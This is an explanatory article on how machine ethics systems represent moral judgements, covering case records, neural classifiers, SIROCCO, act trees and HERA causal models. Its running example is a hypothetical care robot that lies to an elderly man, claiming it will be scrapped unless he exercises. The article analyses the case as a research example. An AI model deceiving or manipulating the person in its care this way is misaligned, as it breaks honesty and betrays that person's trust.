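# Data structures for representing moral judgements in machine ethics systems

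## The parts of a moral judgement

Machine ethics is a field shared by computer science and moral philosophy that tries to build machines that act ethically without a person steering each decision. Many of these machines reason explicitly. A program receives a description of a situation, applies an account of right and wrong to it, and returns an answer such as "permissible" or "forbidden". The description must be stored in a data structure, and the program cannot reason about anything that structure cannot represent. Researchers have tried many structures. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer et al., 2020) surveys 48 systems and sorts their input cases into logical statements, numbers and language.

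A data structure for moral judgements has to represent many things, even in a small case. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes a care robot in the household of the elderly Mr Smith that is meant to get him to exercise more and eat healthy food. Mr Smith is very unmotivated, so the robot lies to him, saying that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. The lie works, and Mr Smith does his daily exercises, which keep him healthy.

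One way to represent this case is as a record, a set of named fields that describe one judged act. The record below is an illustration. Lindner and colleagues instead encode the case as a causal model, with a whole number for each good or bad result.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | The care robot |
| Act | Telling a lie about the junkyard (alternative: not lying) |
| Object of the act | Mr Smith |
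| Intention | That Mr Smith be healthy |
| Circumstances | Mr Smith is elderly and unmotivated; the robot's task is to motivate him |
| Consequences | He believes something false; he is motivated; he exercises; he is healthy |
| Evaluations | The false belief is bad; his health is good |
| Verdict | Permissible if the greatest total good decides; forbidden under double effect |

The HERA models have no agent field. Lindner and colleagues list this as a limitation because some ethical principles depend on whether the person who suffers a harm also gets something in return. In the story, the robot deceives Mr Smith, and he gets healthier as a result. If the robot had deceived him for the sake of a neighbour's health, a list of consequences without names would be the same, but many people would judge the lie more harshly.

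An act, in this vocabulary, is whatever the agent does or refrains from doing, as one of the options open to it. Refraining counts because a decision to do nothing has a moral side too; Tolmeijer and colleagues point to the difference between active and passive euthanasia. A complete file on Mr Smith therefore holds a second record, in which the robot does not lie and he goes on skipping his exercises. The object of the act is the person or thing on the receiving end. (In Catholic moral theology "object" means the kind of act that the agent chooses, which in this story would be lying and not Mr Smith.)

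The intention field records the agent's aim, which may be only one of the act's many consequences. Circumstances are the facts surrounding the act. *ApplE* (2025), an ontology for applied ethics (a formal vocabulary of classes and the relations between them), calls these "context" and defines it as the circumstances in which an event occurs. Deciding which circumstances to record is difficult. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) discusses a program that must either censor or keep a social media post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph. The photograph shows a naked child, it documents the horrors of war, and the woman it portrays is still alive. The weight of each fact depends on the rest of the context, including the platform's audience. If the person filling in the record omits one of these facts, later steps cannot recover it.

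Consequences are states of affairs that the act brings about or prevents. An evaluation attaches a moral value to some part of the record, as a label, a grade or a number, and the verdict is the overall result for the act. Baum and Slavkovik separate evaluations from verdicts because the same evaluations can lead to different verdicts under different rules. In their example, keeping the photograph scores four "moral points" and censoring it scores three. Under a rule that any positive score is good enough, both options are permissible, though keeping the photograph is better. If historical preservation takes priority over everything else, only keeping it is permissible. Terms such as permissible, forbidden and obligatory name an act's deontic status, which follows from an evaluation only when a rule connects the two.

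This is also why Mr Smith's record has two verdicts. The lie does more good than harm, so a verdict based on the total favours it. The principle of double effect, which *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) traces to Catholic theology, allows an agent to accept harm as a side effect of a good act but not to intend the harm or use it as a means. The principle forbids the lie because the robot uses a harm, Mr Smith's false belief, to get him moving.

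### Which fields each family of theory needs

Philosophers commonly sort ethical theories into three families. Consequentialists hold that an act's outcomes determine whether it is right. Under utilitarianism, the best-known version, the right act is the one that produces the most overall well-being, or utility, where utility is a number expressing how good or bad something is. A consequentialist program reads the consequences of the lie and of its alternative, along with their evaluations, and can skip the intention field. The record is therefore short, but it is not easy to fill in. As Tolmeijer and colleagues note, some outcomes would have happened anyway (Mr Smith might have taken up exercise by himself), and two reasonable measures of well-being can give different answers.

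Deontologists judge an act by whether it accords with duties, rules and rights. The act field matters most here, because a rule against lying applies to the robot's words as soon as the record classes them as a lie. Sources differ on whether a deontologist also needs the consequences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent survey, gives the textbook account, on which duties constrain action regardless of the consequences. Tolmeijer and colleagues list both mental states and consequences among the inputs of a deontological system, and they add that outcomes can count when two acts differ in nothing else. This looser account is probably the better basis for a record, because a duty to help people in distress is hard to apply without some idea of whether an act will help them.

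The intention field matters even more to this family. Tolmeijer and colleagues imagine that John tries to deceive Sally about the shortest way to work but is misinformed, so he accidentally tells her the truth. A Kantian would say that John acted wrongly. Without an intention field, his record would be identical to that of an honest man who gave the same directions.

For virtue ethicists, a good act is one that a person of good character, with dispositions such as courage or benevolence, would perform. Mr Smith's record is of little use to them because it names the agent and describes only one act, while a virtue is a standing trait. Tolmeijer and colleagues argue that even a series of acts does not establish a virtue unless the reasons behind them are clear. A virtue ethicist would want many records of the same robot, with the reasons for each act, and would first have to decide whether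 a robot has a character at all. This may be part of why none of the 48 surveyed systems relied on virtue ethics alone. The approach has since become somewhat more common. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists seven virtue-based works published between 2017 and 2023.

Some philosophers, called particularists, distrust all general moral theories and hold that a feature that counts against one act may count in favour of another. A record of their judgements needs every field, and they can never be sure that the list of fields is complete.

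### Judgements, norms, principles and theories

"The robot was wrong to lie to Mr Smith" is a judgement on one act by a particular agent on a particular occasion, and a record can hold it. "Lying to a person in one's care is forbidden, except in an emergency" is a norm, which gives a whole kind of act a moral status under stated conditions, whoever the agent is. An ethical principle is more abstract. "Choose the option with the highest total utility" does not mention lying or care, and is a procedure for computing a verdict from the contents of a record. An ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, is a general account of what makes acts right or wrong, and philosophers draw principles from it.

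People can use these words loosely in conversation with little harm, but in software the differences between them determine where each part is stored. HERA keeps its models of situations separate from its principles, and a program takes one of each to work out whether the act is permissible. The same description of Mr Smith can therefore be tested against several principles without anyone editing it. A norm alone, however, does not show which theory it came from. Rule utilitarians adopt whatever rules will maximise well-being in the long run, and a machine built on their theory may follow the same rules as a Kantian machine. A designer who wants the machine to distinguish between the two theories has to store the theory as well, which some systems do in a separate file.

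### Which machines need such records

Many machines behave well without containing any representation of a moral judgement. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor starts with ethical impact agents, whose actions merely have ethical effects, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. His last kind is full ethical agents, which have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do. The two kinds in between are the ones that matter for data structures.

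An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. Moor's examples are a cash machine that pays out the right amount and an aircraft device that warns pilots when they are near the ground. The designers of a cash machine cared about honest dealing, but the machine contains no representation of honesty. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and can resolve conflicts between its principles reasonably. A care robot that could only speak sentences from an approved list of truths would be an implicit agent. It would never lie to Mr Smith, and would need no record to avoid lying. A robot that weighs the lie against the alternative has to represent both options, their consequences, and how good or bad those consequences are.

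Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, had already granted that the difference may in some cases be only a matter of degree. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, object more strongly. In their view, a machine that uses a table of numbers for the possible outcomes to pick the course of action with the highest utility is still an implicit agent, much as a pocket calculator is. They propose a test for explicit agency that an outside observer can apply. First, some theory of which acts count as ethical must predict the machine's behaviour in part, and do so better than any other known theory. Second, it must be impossible to guarantee that the machine will always choose an act that the theory counts as ethical. A robotic floor cleaner is therefore an implicit agent if its maker can prove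 that it will never push a toddler down the stairs.

By that test, a program that applies one fixed principle to a hand-written record of Mr Smith would be implicit too, however rich the record. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues want to know when the ordinary legal liability rules for defective products stop being adequate, and predictability is a sensible test for that purpose. Moor's distinction is more useful for choosing a data structure, because it depends on what the machine represents.

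### Four formats and five tasks

A record labels each piece of information, so people can read it and fill it in without much training, and a designer can add a field later. However, it does not show how the fields relate to each other. In the table above, the false belief and the exercise are linked only by the order in which someone typed them.

A tuple is a list in which each entry's position determines what it means. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* uses a tuple of seven parts for its double-effect model, built for a smart home that controls the lights during a fire. A list whose entries are all numbers is a vector. Mr Smith's case might become (−1, +2), with invented numbers for the harm to honesty and the benefit to health. Programs can add vectors, compare them and train neural networks on them, but this one leaves out the robot, Mr Smith and the course of events.

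Logical formulas state facts and rules in a notation with fixed rules of inference. *Lies(robot, smith)* records a fact, and *Lies(x, y) → Wrongs(x, y)*, read as holding for every x and y, expresses a norm. A program can derive *Wrongs(robot, smith)* from these two formulas, so nobody has to enter it separately.

A graph consists of points connected by arrows. Here the lie leads to the false belief, the belief to motivation, the motivation to exercise, and the exercise to health. A program can follow the arrows, or remove a point and check what else disappears.

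Whether a format is any good depends on what a machine has to do with it, and five tasks come up again and again.

*Comparing options.* Lindner and colleagues define an act as permissible for a utilitarian when no alternative yields more total utility. A record of the lie alone is therefore not enough for a utilitarian verdict. The format must also record the alternatives in a way that allows them to be compared, though it need not rank every pair. Baum and Slavkovik ask only for a partial ranking.

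To tell means from side effects, a program needs some record of what caused what. Suppose the robot had given Mr Smith a truthful talk about exercise, which got him moving but also left him with the mistaken idea that the robot used to work in a hospital. As in the original story, the results are one false belief and one healthier man, so a list of good and bad results cannot distinguish the two cases. Yet the doctrine of double effect forbids the lie in the original story because the false belief is the means of improving Mr Smith's health.

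Norms have exceptions, and Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that a designer who amends the rule for each one ends up with an extremely long rule. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that can greatly reduce the risk of a serious accident by breaking a traffic rule. Designers want to be able to add an exception without rewriting everything else, so that the program withdraws its usual conclusion when the unusual fact is present.

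In case-based reasoning, a program finds earlier cases that resemble the new one and applies their conclusions to it. The comparison requires that the cases share fields and that people filled them in consistently. Resemblance can also mislead. If every lie in the stored cases left somebody worse off, the program may learn to treat only the harm as wrong and so classify the lie to Mr Smith as acceptable.

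*Explaining a verdict.* Moor thought that asking a robot to justify its decisions would test its competence more credibly than comparing those decisions with human ones, because humans so often disagree about ethics. HERA returns each verdict along with the conditions of the principle that the act met or violated. The prototype robot IMMANUEL uses these to tell people that the principle of double effect rules out lying because a lie would use a bad means. A program given only the vector (−1, +2) could report only that the total was positive.

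## Case records that name the agent, the act and its object

Records for case-based reasoning range from a string of a few phrases to a file of more than 130 entries, but they all begin with who did what.

### A neural network that reads short cases

The philosopher Marcello Guarini uses some of the shortest case records. *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013) presents the Moral Case Classifier, an artificial neural network that reads a brief description of killing someone or allowing someone to die and outputs "permissible" or "impermissible". Its vocabulary is small enough to list in a short table.

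| Field | Possible entries |
|---|---|
| Agent | Jack or Jill |
| Act | Killing, or allowing to die |
| Object of the act | Jack or Jill |
| Motive | Six options, such as self-defence, revenge or making money |
| Consequence | Eight options, such as freedom from an imposed burden, or the saving of many innocent lives |

The phrases enter the network one at a time, each as a vector. After each phrase, the network copies the values of its 24 hidden units (the units between input and output) into 24 context units, which feed back in with the next phrase. This lets it build up a representation of the case. Jack has the same vector whether he kills or dies, so only the order of the phrases distinguishes the agent from the object of the act.

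The target output for a complete case was 1 if the act was permissible and −1 if it was not. Guarini trained networks in two ways. In the first, the target stayed at zero until the network had received the whole case. In the second, the network had to classify the case while the phrases were still coming in. The second method worked far better, even for some networks that could not learn at all by the first. Guarini used it to train a network on 59 cases, and the network then classified 267 new ones.

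Some of these cases follow Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 argument about abortion. She asked readers to imagine that kidnappers have connected them to a violinist, who needs their kidneys for nine months and will die if they disconnect themselves. Thomson argued that if disconnecting is permissible, so is abortion after rape, although some people would say that disconnecting is letting die and abortion is killing. Guarini trained the network to accept letting someone die to gain freedom from an imposed burden, and to reject killing for the same purpose. The network followed this pattern in all 4 training cases and all 33 test cases of each kind.

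The network had also learned something about the separate features. It classified the bare case "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, although it had never trained on that case. When Guarini replaced the act with a meaningless vector, so that Jill did something unspecified to Jack and freedom from an imposed burden resulted, the output was "permissible". Apparently killing moves the output towards impermissible, freedom from an imposed burden moves it towards permissible, and killing has the larger effect when both are present.

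Each case also produces a pattern of values across the 24 hidden units, which amounts to a point in a space of 24 dimensions. Nobody had told the network which cases were alike, yet permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly along the direction in which the points varied most. To measure how near a case lies to a whole group, Guarini used the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

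Here x is the case, μ is the group's average, and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how much the group's members vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. With a single dimension, d is the number of standard deviations between the case and the average. A point 4 units from the averages of two groups is therefore closer to the group with a standard deviation of 4 than to the group with a standard deviation of 1.

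By this measure, a case of killing to escape an imposed burden lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, even though the network classified it as impermissible. According to Guarini, killing counts against the act and freedom counts for it throughout the network, but freedom has more weight than killing in the hidden units and less at the output. A different measure of distance might not give this result, and Guarini knew of no empirical work testing which measure fits human judgements of moral similarity.

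People sometimes change their minds when they consider near misses like this one. In the contrast-case method, a reasoner compares two cases that differ in one respect and have different verdicts, and asks whether that difference justifies the verdicts. Thomson can be read as using this method to argue that one of two verdicts must be given up if the distinction between killing and letting die can't justify both. Guarini's records make such pairs easy to find, because the two cases differ only in the act field, but the network has no way to use them. Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, had already concluded from earlier simulations that a network might manage nontrivial classification without moral principles, but that reclassification was "more problematic". This is to be expected, because anyone who revises a verdict has to identify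 the difference between the cases and decide how much it matters elsewhere, which comes close to stating a norm. The 2013 paper leaves room for a second, reflective process that would read the hidden units and do this, but the classifier has no such process. To change a verdict, a designer would have to relabel the case and retrain the network, which might also change other verdicts.

In this format, Mr Smith's case might become *robot / lies to / Smith / to improve his health / false belief results / good health results*. The string is an illustration, since Guarini's network has no terms for robots or lies. It improves on the vector (−1, +2) because it names both parties and the motive, but it does not record that the robot improved Mr Smith's health by means of the false belief.

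### Engineering cases tied to a professional code

Real cases need more than five fields. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has a Board of Ethical Review that has ruled on engineers' dilemmas for decades. The NSPE case database links these rulings to the relevant sections of the society's code of ethics. Bruce McLaren used this material to build a program called SIROCCO (System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and Codes).

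The articles of such a code are very abstract norms. An engineer must put the safety of the public first, for example, and the code cannot list every situation in which that duty applies. McLaren (2006), in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, argues that first-order logic is the wrong tool for such principles because they are hard to apply by formal deduction. The board still applies them regularly, and when it explains a ruling, it often ties an article to particular facts of the case. After studying hundreds of these opinions, McLaren and Ashley (2000), in *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases*, proposed that these ties gradually give the article an extensional definition, which defines it by its examples. An intensional definition would state the conditions that every instance has to meet.

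Somebody has to transcribe a case before SIROCCO can use it. *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* (McLaren and Ashley, 1999) describes a deliberately limited language for this and a web tool for entering cases. The transcriber breaks the story into short facts, words them in the permitted vocabulary and puts them in order of time.

*Responsibility for Public Safety and the Obligation of Client Confidentiality* (1999), a teaching case adapted from the board's Case 90-5, is about a structural engineer named Duchane. The illustrative list below imitates SIROCCO's ordered facts in plain English and is not taken from the program.

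1. The tenants of an apartment building sue its owners over annoying but harmless defects.
2. The owners' attorney hires Duchane to inspect the building and testify.
3. Duchane discovers structural defects that threaten the tenants' safety.
4. Duchane reports the defects to the attorney.
5. The attorney tells Duchane to keep them confidential.
6. Duchane says nothing to the tenants. (This is the act in question.)

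Every line has its own agent and act, and most have an object, so this record is a sequence of small records. It also links the code's article on public safety to facts 3 and 6, and its article on confidentiality to facts 2 and 5. In the original case, the board found that the engineer should have told the tenants and the authorities.

Given a new problem in this form, SIROCCO searches its stored cases in two stages. *Helping a CBR Program Know What It Knows* (McLaren and Ashley, 2001) describes the method as structural mapping, in which the program matches the people and events of one case with those of another. An architect who finds a cracked beam and keeps quiet at a developer's request would map onto Duchane, and the developer onto the attorney, even though the two stories share hardly any nouns. The program then suggests articles of the code and past cases that may be relevant, but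 it does not output a verdict. For Duchane's problem, a useful answer would include both the article on safety and the article on confidentiality, because the difficulty is the conflict between them.

*Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (McLaren, 2003) tests whether the links between articles and facts improve SIROCCO's predictions. It compares the complete program with an ablated version that has the links switched off, and with a program that searches the full text of the cases and has no such links. The complete SIROCCO predicted the relevant articles and past cases better than either. This is good evidence for storing the board's reasons along with its rulings, at least if the aim is to find the right material for a human to read.

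The order of events was less useful for retrieval. In *Can temporal representation and reasoning make a difference in automated legal reasoning?*, McLaren and Ashley (2011) measured how much time-ordering contributed to finding relevant norms and cases, and the results were negative. This is a little surprising, because order matters a great deal ethically. If Duchane had discovered the defects only after the owners had repaired them, his silence would have harmed nobody. Order probably matters more for deciding whether someone broke a norm than for finding which norms are relevant, and retrieval tests measure only the second. McLaren and Ashley still expected temporal representation to be useful for legal cases.

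Another weakness of all case-based programs is that some stored case is always the nearest match, however poor the match is. In the 2001 experiments, McLaren and Ashley found that SIROCCO would sometimes do better to report that it had no relevant knowledge. They added three rules that use information about the matching process to decide when the program should withhold advice, which improved its advice overall.

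*ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) extends the same idea with large language models. It also uses the engineering board's cases, and its record has nine kinds of entry: roles, principles, obligations, states, resources, actions, events, capabilities and constraints. The agent appears mainly as the holder of a role. This suits professional ethics, where many of an engineer's duties come from the role, and would suit a care robot fairly well too.

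Rauch and Weber demonstrate the system on the board's Case 24-2, about an engineer who uses AI in design work. A language model processes the text in three passes, and a human user corrects and approves the entries after each one. The first pass yields 49 entries on the situation, such as the engineer's lack of competence in AI. The second yields 74 on professional requirements, such as the obligation to verify AI-generated designs. The third adds 3 events and 7 actions, with 12 time relations and 6 causal chains between them. The later analysis lists 6 actions that the engineer took and 5 alternatives that nobody pursued, such as hiring a specialist or declining the project. SIROCCO's list of facts has no separate category for such alternatives.

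A file this detailed has drawbacks. One of the causal chains runs from the engineer's lack of competence to the violation of an obligation. The violation is a judgement on what the engineer did. The lack of competence does not cause it in the way that a cracked beam causes a collapse. A program that follows causal arrows to work out what would have happened otherwise should treat judgements and events differently. Rauch and Weber report no accuracy figures, and the demonstration does not establish whether 130 entries find better precedents than six well-chosen facts would.

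### One act under several descriptions

Whoever fills in the act field has to choose a description, and the choice can settle the verdict. Duchane's act can be accurately described as keeping a client's confidence or as concealing a danger to the tenants, and the care robot's as motivating Mr Smith or as lying to him. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe raised this problem against Kant in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958). Kant's test asks whether a person could will that everyone act on the same rule, and Anscombe objected that the test is useless until someone stipulates which description of the act is relevant. She thought Kant was so strict about lying that it never occurred to him that a lie could be described as anything else.

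A restricted vocabulary such as SIROCCO's partly solves this problem. If every transcriber has to use the same verbs, similar acts should receive similar descriptions, and the program can match them. But if the list includes "withholds information" and not "conceals a danger", every transcriber will leave out what worried the board, even though the records are consistent.

In *Universal Moral Grammar* (2007) and *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), the legal scholar John Mikhail proposes that people who hear a story about an action unconsciously build an act tree, a diagram whose nodes are descriptions of what the agent did and whose links record how those descriptions relate. The idea comes from Alvin Goldman's *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). Mikhail's theory belongs to a tradition that models moral psychology on Noam Chomsky's linguistics, in which speakers apply a grammar they cannot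 state. *“Ought Implies Can” as a Principle of the Moral Faculty* (Kürthy, 2019) defends this analogy as the most productive framework for studying moral cognition.

The usual example is the trolley problem. A runaway train is heading for five men. A bystander moves a switch, which turns the train onto a side track, where it kills one man. The act tree looks roughly like this:

```
saving the five men
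        |
        |        killing a man
        |       /
 turning the train
        |
 moving the switch
```

Each line from an upper node to a lower one stands for the word "by". The bystander saves the five by turning the train, and turns the train by moving the switch. The bystander also kills a man by turning the train. "Moving a switch" and "killing a man" are therefore nodes in the same structure, so nobody has to choose one as the real description of the act.

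The "by" relation is irreflexive, since nobody does a thing by doing that very thing. It is asymmetric, since if the bystander turns the train by moving the switch, the bystander does not move the switch by turning the train. It is also transitive, so if the bystander turns the train by moving the switch and saves the five by turning the train, the bystander saves the five by moving the switch. These properties make the tree a partial order, in which some pairs of nodes, such as "saving the five" and "killing a man", have no order between them. The bystander does not save the five by killing the man, since the five would survive even if the side track were empty.

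In the footbridge version, an agent stops the train by throwing a man off a bridge into its path. The agent saves the five by making the train hit the man, so the collision lies on the main trunk of the tree, where each node is a means to the ones above it. Side effects sit on branches, as the collision does in the switch version. Most people accept moving the switch but reject throwing the man, and Mikhail attributes the difference to the collision's position in the tree. The verdict under the double-effect principle can therefore be determined from the tree's structure.

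In Mikhail's analysis of the throw, "killing the man" also belongs on a side branch in this version, because the man's body would have stopped the train even if he had somehow survived. The trunk still contains a battery, the legal term for harmful or offensive contact without consent. The agent cannot claim that this contact was a side effect.

Drawn as a tree, again only for illustration, Mr Smith's case has a straight trunk. The robot gets him to exercise by motivating him, motivates him by deceiving him, and deceives him by uttering a sentence about the junkyard. If the robot had given him the truthful talk about exercise instead, his mistaken idea about the hospital would be on a side branch.

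Philosophers disagree about what the nodes are. Goldman treats moving the switch and killing the man as two acts, the first of which generates the second. Anscombe and Donald Davidson treat them as a single act with many descriptions. A program can store the tree either way, but it must not add up evaluations as if each node were a separate deed. Otherwise, if a tree contained "turning the train on a man", "killing a man" and "causing a death", the program would count one death against the bystander three times.

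The tree also does not limit the number of descriptions. The bystander also scratches the paint on the switch, disturbs the air and makes a noise. To deal with this, Mikhail looks for a short list of morally significant acts, such as battery and homicide, borrows their definitions from the law, and puts those acts in the tree. This works well for trolley problems, which are mostly about bodily harm. It would work less well for Duchane, whose offence was to keep quiet, and the law has no equally precise definition of a lie told for the hearer's good.

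### Features that count for an act in one case and against it in another

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, has a deeper objection to fixed fields. Marrone (2021), in *A particularistic moral mind*, summarises his position as the claim that there are no general or universal moral principles and that acting morally does not consist in applying principles to cases. Dancy bases this on holism about reasons, the view that a feature's moral weight can disappear or reverse from one case to the next. For example, a false statement normally counts against the speaker, but in a bluffing card game it is part of the fun, and a player who refused to bluff would spoil the game.

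Both case records can safely include the entry "false statement", but problems arise when a designer permanently labels that entry "bad" or a program counts two cases as similar because they share it. Dancy also suggested that neural networks might explain how people can learn right from wrong without rules, and Guarini explored that suggestion in simulations.

Guarini's reply distinguishes several views that are easy to confuse. In notation that is not Guarini's, suppose each feature *i* of a case adds a weight *wᵢ* to a total, where the weight is positive if the feature supports permissibility and negative if it opposes it.

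| View | How the weight *wᵢ* behaves from case to case |
|---|---|
| Atomism | Its sign and its size never change |
| Weak contributory standards (Guarini) | Its size varies, but its sign stays the same wherever certain stated conditions hold |
| Moderate holism (Dancy) | It has a default sign, which other features can cancel or reverse |
| Extreme holism | It has no default sign, only a sign in each context |
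| Ultra holism | No separate weights exist, and only the whole case counts |

Guarini's main argument against the last two is about learning. Suppose a learner knows the verdict on a case with features 1 and 2, and on another with features 2, 3 and 4, and then meets a case with features 1 and 4. If features carry no tendency from one case to the next, the earlier verdicts don't help, and the learner would need a lookup table with a verdict for every possible combination. But people do judge new cases, and so did the network. Dancy shares this worry, which seems to be why his own view allows defaults.

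The disagreement with moderate holism is narrower, and Guarini approaches it through three stories. In the first, a large man is stuck in the only exit of a cave, and the people inside can escape only by killing him. In the second, they can escape by wounding him gravely. In the third, they need only ask him to make an effort. The people inside escape in all three. If saving so many lives reduced the weight of killing to zero, the first story would contain nothing bad and should resemble the third. But it resembles the second far more, and nobody would defend the killing by pointing out that it is fine to ask a man to move. Killing therefore still counts against the act in the first story, even for someone who thinks the lives saved outweigh it.

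That is convincing for killing, but it does not show that lying works the same way at the card table. For such cases Guarini relies on conditions attached to the feature. The feature counts only if an enabling condition holds, and a disabling condition stops it from counting. Amplifiers and attenuators change only how much it counts. Planning a killing in advance makes a bank robbery worse, but in a war of self-defence careful planning may limit the killing and so make it less bad. A designer could handle the card game by recording that all the players have agreed to the bluffing, which disables the usual objection to false statements.

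The relation between agent and object can also be a condition. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, gives the example of Habib, who is allowed to promise to take Jasmine to a parade because he is her father. A stranger would have to ask her parents first. If a record names Habib and Jasmine but omits how they are related, a system cannot use it to tell whether the promise is kind or alarming.

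How far this answers Dancy depends on the length of the lists. Guarini calls a list surveyable if it is short enough for a person to use in practical reasoning, and grants that an unsurveyable list of enabling and disabling conditions would undermine a standard as a guide to conduct. The 2010 paper notes that the Debian 4.0 operating system had over 200 million lines of code, which would fill about 1,000 printed volumes, and that a computer might make good use of a moral principle of that length. However, no person could check such a principle, and it would explain very little. The same paper notes that one program learned a surveyable principle from examples in medical ethics, but in a very limited domain.

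The simulations cannot settle the question. Guarini chose the phrases and supplied the verdicts, and a vocabulary of two people, two acts and fourteen motives and consequences allows few cases where a feature that usually counts against an act counts in its favour, or the reverse. If the training cases contain no bluffing games, a network can count every falsehood against the speaker and still classify every training case correctly.

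The safest way to design a record is to store features without marking them as always good or always bad, and to leave space for the conditions under which they count. If Mr Smith had told the robot last month to use any trick it liked to get him out of his chair, many people would see the junkyard story as a favour and hardly as a deception. Someone could enter his request in the circumstances row of the table of fields for his case, but the Moral Case Classifier has no phrase for it.

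## Graphs that link acts to their consequences

An act tree shows which acts are means and which are side effects, but whoever draws it must already know this. With a causal graph, the designer states what each event depends on, and the program identifies the means by changing one event and recalculating the others. HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), the software library Lindner and colleagues used to model the lie to Mr Smith, works this way.

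The format grew out of two older tools. Bentzen (2016), in *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics*, combined Judea Pearl's causal graphs with a logic of agency associated with John Horty, so that one model could represent what agents intend, what their acts cause and how good or bad the results are. The framework allowed for several agents and could distinguish those who influenced an outcome from bystanders. HERA kept the graph, but its models describe the options of a single agent.

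### The parts of a causal agency model

Lindner and colleagues define a causal agency model as a six-part tuple, (A, C, F, I, u, W). The table shows the tuple for Mr Smith, using their values but replacing their numbered letters with words.

| Part | What it holds | Mr Smith's case |
|---|---|---|
| A | Acts, each true or false | Lying; refraining from lying |
| C | Consequences, each true or false | False belief; motivated; exercises; healthy |
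| F | A structural equation for each consequence | The four equations below |
| I | What the agent intends by each act | By lying: the lie itself, and health |
| u | Utilities, as whole numbers | False belief −1; healthy +5; not healthy −5 |
| W | The options, with exactly one act true in each | Lie, or refrain |

A structural equation states what a consequence depends on:

```
false_belief := lie
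motivated    := false_belief
exercises    := motivated
healthy      := exercises
```

The sign := means that the right side determines the left, and not the reverse. For example, if a physiotherapist got Mr Smith to exercise, he would become healthy, but he would not start to believe the story about the junkyard. Equations can also contain "and", "or" and "not". The equations must not form a loop, so the program can start from the chosen act and work out each consequence in turn.

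To find causes, HERA uses the but-for test familiar from law. An event *y* is a but-for cause of an event *z*, under option *w* of model *M*, when two things hold:

M, w ⊨ y ∧ z  and  M₍¬y₎, w ⊨ ¬z

The symbol ⊨ means that the model makes the formula true. The left half requires that both events happen. For the right half, the program sets *y* to false regardless of *y*'s own equation, recalculates everything that depends on *y*, and checks whether *z* becomes false. Suppose it sets the variable for Mr Smith's false belief to false but leaves the lie in place, as if he had heard the lie and not believed it. He is then unmotivated, skips his exercises and is unhealthy. His false belief is therefore a but-for cause of his health.

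Much of machine ethics uses simpler methods than causal graphs. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, describe two common shortcuts. Some designers include the death in the definition of the act, so that pulling a railway switch becomes equivalent to shooting someone. Others compare the world before and after the act and attribute every change to it. If a hitman shoots one of the people on the track before the train arrives, that comparison attributes the death to the person at the switch. The but-for test avoids this mistake because the victim would have died whatever happened to the switch.

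### The lie under three principles

HERA stores each ethical principle as a logical formula and checks it against the model. The utilitarian formula adds up the utilities of all consequences that hold under an option, including things that do not happen, and compares the totals. Lying gives −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining gives −5, so the robot is permitted to lie but not to refrain.

The Pareto principle permits every option that no other option dominates. One option dominates another if it keeps all the other's good consequences, brings no bad consequence that the other lacks, and is better in at least one respect. Lying leads to better health but also to a false belief, and refraining has neither effect, so no option dominates the other and both are permissible. Only the signs of the utilities matter, so the robot would still be permitted to stay honest even if the exercises were worth +500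 to Mr Smith.

The principle of double effect has five conditions, which refer to the "direct consequences" of an act. In HERA, a consequence is direct if the act is a but-for cause of it, however long the causal chain.

| Condition | The lie to Mr Smith | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The act itself is good or indifferent | The lie has utility 0 | Met |
| No intended consequence is bad | Health, the only one, has +5 | Met |
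| Some intended consequence is good | Health has +5 | Met |
| No bad consequence is a cause of a good one | The false belief (−1) is a but-for cause of health (+5) | Violated |
| The direct consequences have a positive total | −1 + 5 = 4 | Met |

The lie violates only the ban on bad means. The same check can distinguish the lie from the truthful talk about exercise that left Mr Smith with a mistaken idea about the robot's past. In an illustrative encoding of that story, both the mistaken idea and his motivation to exercise depend directly on the talk. If the program removes the mistaken idea, he still exercises, so the idea is a side effect and double effect permits the talk.

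### The trolley and the boat

Lindner and colleagues give two more models. One represents the bystander at the trolley switch with the equations *one_dies := throw* and *five_die := not throw*. Each death counts −1 and each survival +1, so throwing the switch totals 4 and refraining totals −4. The one person's death does not cause the rescue, since the five would still live if the program removed that death.

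This model also exposes a gap in the definitions. Lindner and colleagues define a direct consequence as a variable that the act makes true, but the survival of the five is represented by a variable that the act makes false. If the definition is read literally, the balance for throwing the switch would be −1, and the principle of double effect would forbid it. Their verdict requires counting prevented events too.

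In the boat case, an overloaded boat is about to sink. If the crew throws the biggest man into the sea, he dies and the other three passengers live. If it doesn't, all four drown.

```
ship_sinks   := not throw
big_man_dies := throw or ship_sinks
three_die    := ship_sinks
```

With the same values for deaths and survivals, throwing him gives −1 + 3 = 2, and refraining gives −1 − 3 = −4. The paper's verdicts for all three cases follow.

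| Principle | Throw switch | Refrain | Throw man | Refrain | Lie | Refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
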